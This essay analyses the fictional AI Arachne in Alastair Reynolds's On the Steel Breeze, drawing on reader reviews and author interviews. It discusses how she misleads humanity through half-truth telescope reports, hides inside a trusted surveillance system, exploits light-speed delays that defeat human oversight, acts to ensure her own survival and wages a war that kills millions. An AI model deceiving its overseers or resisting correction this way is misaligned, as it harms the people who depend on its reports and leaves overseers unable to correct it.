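Kanu makes this plea long after a war with Arachne, a machine mind, has killed millions of people. Arachne began as the software of a telescope, but by the time of the story she is inside the Mechanism and can use it, so readers often mistake her for the Mechanism itself. Gerhard, for example, writes on Goodreads that the Mechanism becomes "corrupted" and lies about conditions on Crucible.

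### Where Arachne came from

Deighton calls Arachne a "machine distributed consciousness", a mind spread over many machines, which oversees the data from the Ocular telescope and has got into the systems of the Surveilled World. Two Goodreads readers also link her to the telescope. Tomislav says she evolved from software designed to run an observation platform adaptively, and reherrma, a German reader, says she came into being to control Ocular and has since infiltrated large parts of all technical systems, so that ordinary machines suddenly become dangerous. Skran doesn't mention the telescope, but he writes that she "infected" the Mechanism, which also implies that she came from outside it.

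Insight from the Sightless' *the risks and rewards of machine intelligence in On The Steel Breeze* (2013) instead describes Arachne as an intelligence that people designed to govern the Providers, the construction robots they sent ahead to Crucible, and that has outgrown its design. The telescope origin is better supported, since three readers report it independently. The Provider account probably describes what she was doing at Crucible by the time people arrived. The review does not support the idea that she grew out of the Mechanism, because it treats the Mechanism as a separate system that she abuses.

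None of these reviewers names Arachne's builder. The person most likely to know is Arethusa, the founder of the merfolk, who was once a woman called Lin Wei and now has the body of a whale. Deighton says that Chiku Yellow goes looking for her because she may know that not all is as it seems on Crucible. This doesn't prove that Arethusa built Arachne.

If Tomislav is right that Arachne evolved, nobody may have decided to make her. The law in the novels forbids building human-level artilects, and Jitendra's employers knew they were working around it. A program that people built to sort telescope data, and that later became a mind, would be much harder to catch, because an inspector would have been right to approve it on its first day.

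### Two Arachnes and a delay of decades

The book has two Arachnes. Shelf Awareness describes the one at Crucible as a "splinter personality" of the original, and Jason, a reader on Goodreads, calls the pair "Arachne near and Arachne far". Another Goodreads reader, Claudia, sees two trios, Chiku's three selves and the artilects. She doesn't list the artilects, but they must be Eunice and the two Arachnes. Like Chiku's selves, the two Arachnes can't send each other messages faster than light.

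How long a message takes depends on how far away Crucible is. Geek Chocolate's interviewer mentioned the "Sentinels of 61 Virginis" to Reynolds, apparently meaning the Watchkeepers, and Reynolds did not correct him. 61 Virginis is a real star about 28 light years away. The reader reherrma gives the distance as 26 light years. Hachette's blurb says that Chiku Green is travelling "thousands of lightyears", which cannot be right for a voyage of a century and a half.

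The other figures in the novel don't quite fit either. At just under 13 per cent of the speed of light, a holoship covers about 19.5 light years in 150 years, and would need about 215 years to cover 28. Relativity doesn't explain the difference, because clocks on board run slow by less than one per cent at that speed. Either Reynolds rounded the length of the voyage down a long way or the planet is closer than 61 Virginis.

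Whether Crucible is 28 or 19.5 light years away makes little difference to anyone on Earth trying to supervise a machine there. At 28 light years, a question sent from Earth in 2365 gets an answer in 2421, 56 years later. At 19.5 light years, the answer takes 39 years. Correcting a mistake takes longer. If the machines do something wrong at 28 light years, Earth sees it 28 years later, and its order to stop arrives 56 years after the event. Earth learns whether the machines obeyed after 84 years. People in the novel live long enough to wait for this, but the machines can act unchecked in the meantime.

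Arachne is one of the machines and oversees the telescope through which Earth sees Crucible, so people waiting for news of the machines would have to rely on Arachne for it. An honest answer would be useful even if it came late, but Arachne might not give one.

In 2014 Reynolds told Geek Chocolate that people would probably always want a human "in the decision room", however clever the machine was, and near enough to deal with it without a delay. He was talking about robot submarines in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa, and he imagined their human operators in orbit around the moon. At Crucible, no human is near enough to do this until the scout ship arrives.

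The delay also means that defeating one Arachne would not stop the other. If Chiku Yellow destroyed the Arachne near Earth, the one at Crucible would not find out for decades, and neither would Chiku Green.

### What she does

The harm begins with Arachne's reports. Shelf Awareness says Ocular's discovery of the Mandala spurs humanity to send millions of people to Crucible. The Mandala and the planet are both real, and people can breathe the air there. But Arachne leaves out the Watchkeepers, which Deighton describes as more than twenty enigmatic spaceships shaped like pine cones. Shelf Awareness calls her reports half-truths, and they are harder to detect than inventions because everything anyone could check may well be true. The colonists don't know that something powerful is already at Crucible when they commit themselves to a voyage they cannot stop.

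Arachne's position inside the Mechanism protects her on Earth. According to Insight from the Sightless, people have relied on the Mechanism for so long that they cannot imagine anything corrupting it. In the opening chapter, for example, Mecufi questions Chiku Yellow in a Lisbon café about her research. She says that she is a free citizen and that if he has a problem he can "take it up with the Mechanism". Neither of them treats this as strange. Two Providers on stilt legs are supervising repairs to the bridge outside the window, and nobody in the café pays them any attention.

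Mecufi has found Chiku because the merfolk are good at detecting data searches that concern them. If they can do that from outside the Surveilled World, Arachne can presumably do it far better from inside. Anyone who looks into her is therefore likely to alert her.

Arachne acts when Chiku Yellow follows up the ghost's warning. The trail leads to a woman on Venus who can put Chiku in touch with Arethusa, and there disaster strikes the space elevator to the surface. Deighton takes this as the moment the Chikus learn they have a dangerous enemy. The search continues to Mars and Saturn's moon Hyperion, and violence also breaks out at the Akinya family estate. Pedro Braga, a guitar maker and Chiku Yellow's lover in Lisbon, dies in one of these attacks, though he never had any quarrel with Arachne.

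At Crucible, the scouts meet the other Arachne, who speaks to them through an avatar. She can no longer hide the Watchkeepers, because the scouts can see them for themselves. The encounter leads to both conversation and war.

### Why she does it

Reviewers agree much more about what Arachne does than about why she does it. Insight from the Sightless says that she will do "what it takes to ensure its survival", which sets her on course for conflict with humanity. This is the reviewer's summary, not a line from the novel, but she has good reason to be afraid in the world of the books. Like Eunice, who has harmed nobody, she is more intelligent than the law allows, so either machine could expect people to destroy it if they found it, whatever its intentions.

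The Watchkeepers' apparent belief that organisms and artilects are bound to fight may have given Arachne another reason. If she learned this from them, or came to agree, she might well decide to strike first. People who discovered what she had done would then try to destroy her, which would help make the belief true. But Deighton, who reports the belief, says only that the Watchkeepers "apparently" hold it, and he doesn't say that Arachne shares it.

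Fear for her own survival does not explain why she let the voyage happen. If she wanted to keep humans away from Crucible, the truth would probably have worked better than the lie, because news of twenty alien ships in orbit might have kept most people at home. Perhaps the discovery of the Mandala was already public before she had a mind of her own. Perhaps she wanted the Watchkeepers to herself and expected a century or more alone with them before anyone arrived. Or she may have needed the expedition, because the machines people sent ahead gave her a way to get there. Jason seems to read it this way on Goodreads, where he says that "a hostile takeover and voyage of a machine intelligence" pre-empts the human one. I don't think any of these explanations is established, and the last two could both be true.

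### How the conflict ends

The war ends partly by negotiation and partly with what Skran calls "relativistic kinetic weapons", which do their damage by speed and need no explosive. The kinetic energy of an object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* is (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 13 per cent of the speed of light, γ is about 1.0086, and each kilogram carries about 7.7 × 10¹⁴ joules, equivalent to roughly 180 kilotons of TNT or a dozen Hiroshima bombs.

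A holoship that hits a stationary rock at cruising speed suffers the same impact as a stationary ship hit by a rock at that speed. Ships that cannot slow down are therefore easy to destroy, and they would also make devastating missiles. One Goodreads reader credits Reynolds with taking seriously how easily people could turn the energies of interstellar travel into weapons.

Another Goodreads reader says that Arachne kills millions of people aboard three holoships and that Chiku is complicit. The reader is appalled that Chiku worries mainly about the elephants on two other ships, and that the characters excuse her part in the killing by saying she had no time to think. The reader adds that "even Peter Singer", the Australian philosopher who argues for giving animals' interests equal weight, would find this perverse.

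In the sequel, people are living on Crucible generations later and the Watchkeepers have left with their three ambassadors, so the settlement gave humans the planet, or at least permission to live on it.

On Earth, the ending is more drastic. Chiku Red says in the prologue that one of her sisters "ended the world". That sister gave her the wooden charm the same morning. Chiku Yellow, who had stayed at home to be safe, had been wearing the charm since the picnic, so she must be the one who did it.

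Red never mentions the Mechanism by name, but her Lisbon seems to have lost both it and the aug. In the first chapter, cyberclippers arrive from across the Atlantic while dirigibles and airpods fill the sky. In the prologue, Red watches sailing ships with rigging and working crews, and only "very occasionally" sees something fly. She has organised Portuguese classes for children and adults, and a surprising number of people have come to rely on her. Hardly anyone would have needed those classes while the aug was translating. Most likely, Arachne had spread so far through the shared systems that Yellow could get rid of her only by bringing them down.

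Red compares this with the Lisbon earthquake of 1755. The sea and then fire destroyed much of the city, and its grand streets date from the rebuilding. She thinks nothing is ever entirely good or bad. She is sorry about everything that happened except the ghost, and remembers that everyone had a good life before.

Red doesn't describe any return of violence, which would be the greatest fear after the Mechanism fell. Sailors from the land and merfolk now work the ships together, whereas in the first chapter Chiku Yellow cannot stand to share an elevator with merfolk. Perhaps the enhancements that dampen aggression outlasted the system, at least in people who already had them. But Red has many friends and is fond of the city, and we can't infer much about the rest of the world from one contented woman's account. Insight from the Sightless complains that more than a century passes on Earth with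 almost no sense that governments or customs change, and this weakens the ending in particular. The reader learns that Yellow saved the world but caused terrible harm in doing so, and sees only a small part of that harm.

### Objections to the machine plot

Deighton complains that the avatar scene verges on fantasy. Deighton accepts Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, but thinks science fiction should still give readers some explanation. Tomislav goes further on Goodreads and calls the whole book science fantasy. He found the motes especially odd. These are glass marbles that release the sender's feelings in the recipient's head when crushed, and Mecufi uses one to persuade Chiku Yellow that he means well.

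The avatar is more plausible than the motes because Reynolds has already shown that machines can make people see and hear things through their implants. The tank in the first novel fooled Sunday this way, and the ghost in Lisbon is only data. A machine that appears to the scouts as a person needs only the same kind of technology.

Geek Native's complaint about the unexplained intelligences is more serious. Reynolds seems to have wanted the Watchkeepers to be mysterious. He agreed when Geek Chocolate's interviewer classed the Sentinels among his "big smart objects", which are vastly intelligent, powerful and inscrutable. Characters who have just met alien machines would not understand them either, which is a good reason to keep the Watchkeepers strange. But it doesn't excuse an ending that depends on negotiating with them, because a reader who doesn't know what the Watchkeepers want cannot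 tell whether the humans bargained well or got lucky.

The excuse is weaker still for Arachne, whom people made. Her motives could have been as clear as Eunice's. One Goodreads reader also finds the information security in the book nonsensical, with "some howlers", which matters because Arachne infiltrates the Mechanism by breaking its security. The same reader regrets that the book neglects the more interesting question of surveillance in favor of a stock conflict between humans and machines. I think this is the best criticism of the plot. The first novel is about whether people should live under a benign system that watches everyone. Making the system hostile in the second novel makes the question easier, since hardly anyone would want to live under it.

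Others liked the machines best. Ru, also on Goodreads, thought the two AIs were the best observed of the secondary characters, although they appear only briefly. A reader on Worlds Without End (2015) most enjoyed the scenes that use moral choices as Turing tests. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. A test of how minds treat others is harder for both humans and machines to pass, and Chiku's worry about the elephants suggests that humans would not always pass it.

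### Reynolds on real AI

Reynolds did not write Arachne as a forecast. In April 2014, seven months after the book came out, he told Geek Chocolate that people had been predicting artificial intelligence since the 1960s and that it was always said to be ten to fifteen years away. He said his computer was faster than the ones he had used as a young scientist but still "stupid as a rock". Machine translation was improving, but he called it a sleight of hand, with no understanding mind behind it. He did not expect dramatic changes in our lifetimes. He also said that a robot close to sentience would want free will and get annoyed at not having it.

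In an interview with the Estonian magazine Reaktor, published on his blog, Reynolds (2020) said he thought reality was catching up with fiction in the mechanics of walking, talking robots, but he wasn't sure that a sentient, autonomous robot was any closer than it had been fifty or a hundred years earlier. He also recalled deciding, about a decade before, that it was time to bring the robot back into science fiction, because the AIs in cyberpunk, the computer-focused science fiction of the 1980s, tended to be mainframes or distributed computers. Eunice is one of his robots, while Arachne is an AI of the older, cyberpunk kind.

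In John Knych's interview *Alastair Reynolds* (2025), Reynolds described large language models as "a very, very amped up predictive text generator", technically impressive but not what he would have called AI. Three AI conferences had invited him to speak that year, and he had told them he knew nothing about the subject and was making it up. He said AI in his books is a set of ideas that generate stories and moral conflicts, with no deeper thinking behind it. He saw real value in using AI to find patterns in medical databases, but he was furious that Meta had trained its models on a library of pirated books that includes about twenty of his titles. He also wanted no AI-generated art in his life, even if he couldn't tell the difference.

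Reynolds worries mostly about what people do with technology. On The Cyberdelic Podcast, recorded around the time of Apple's Vision Pro headset, he discussed his story "End User", about a man who accepts a free pair of augmented-reality glasses. They sell him things until he has no money left, then use him to study what other people look at. The glasses have no mind, and they ruin him by doing what their makers built them to do. Arachne, in much the same way, exploits a system that people let into their heads because it was useful.
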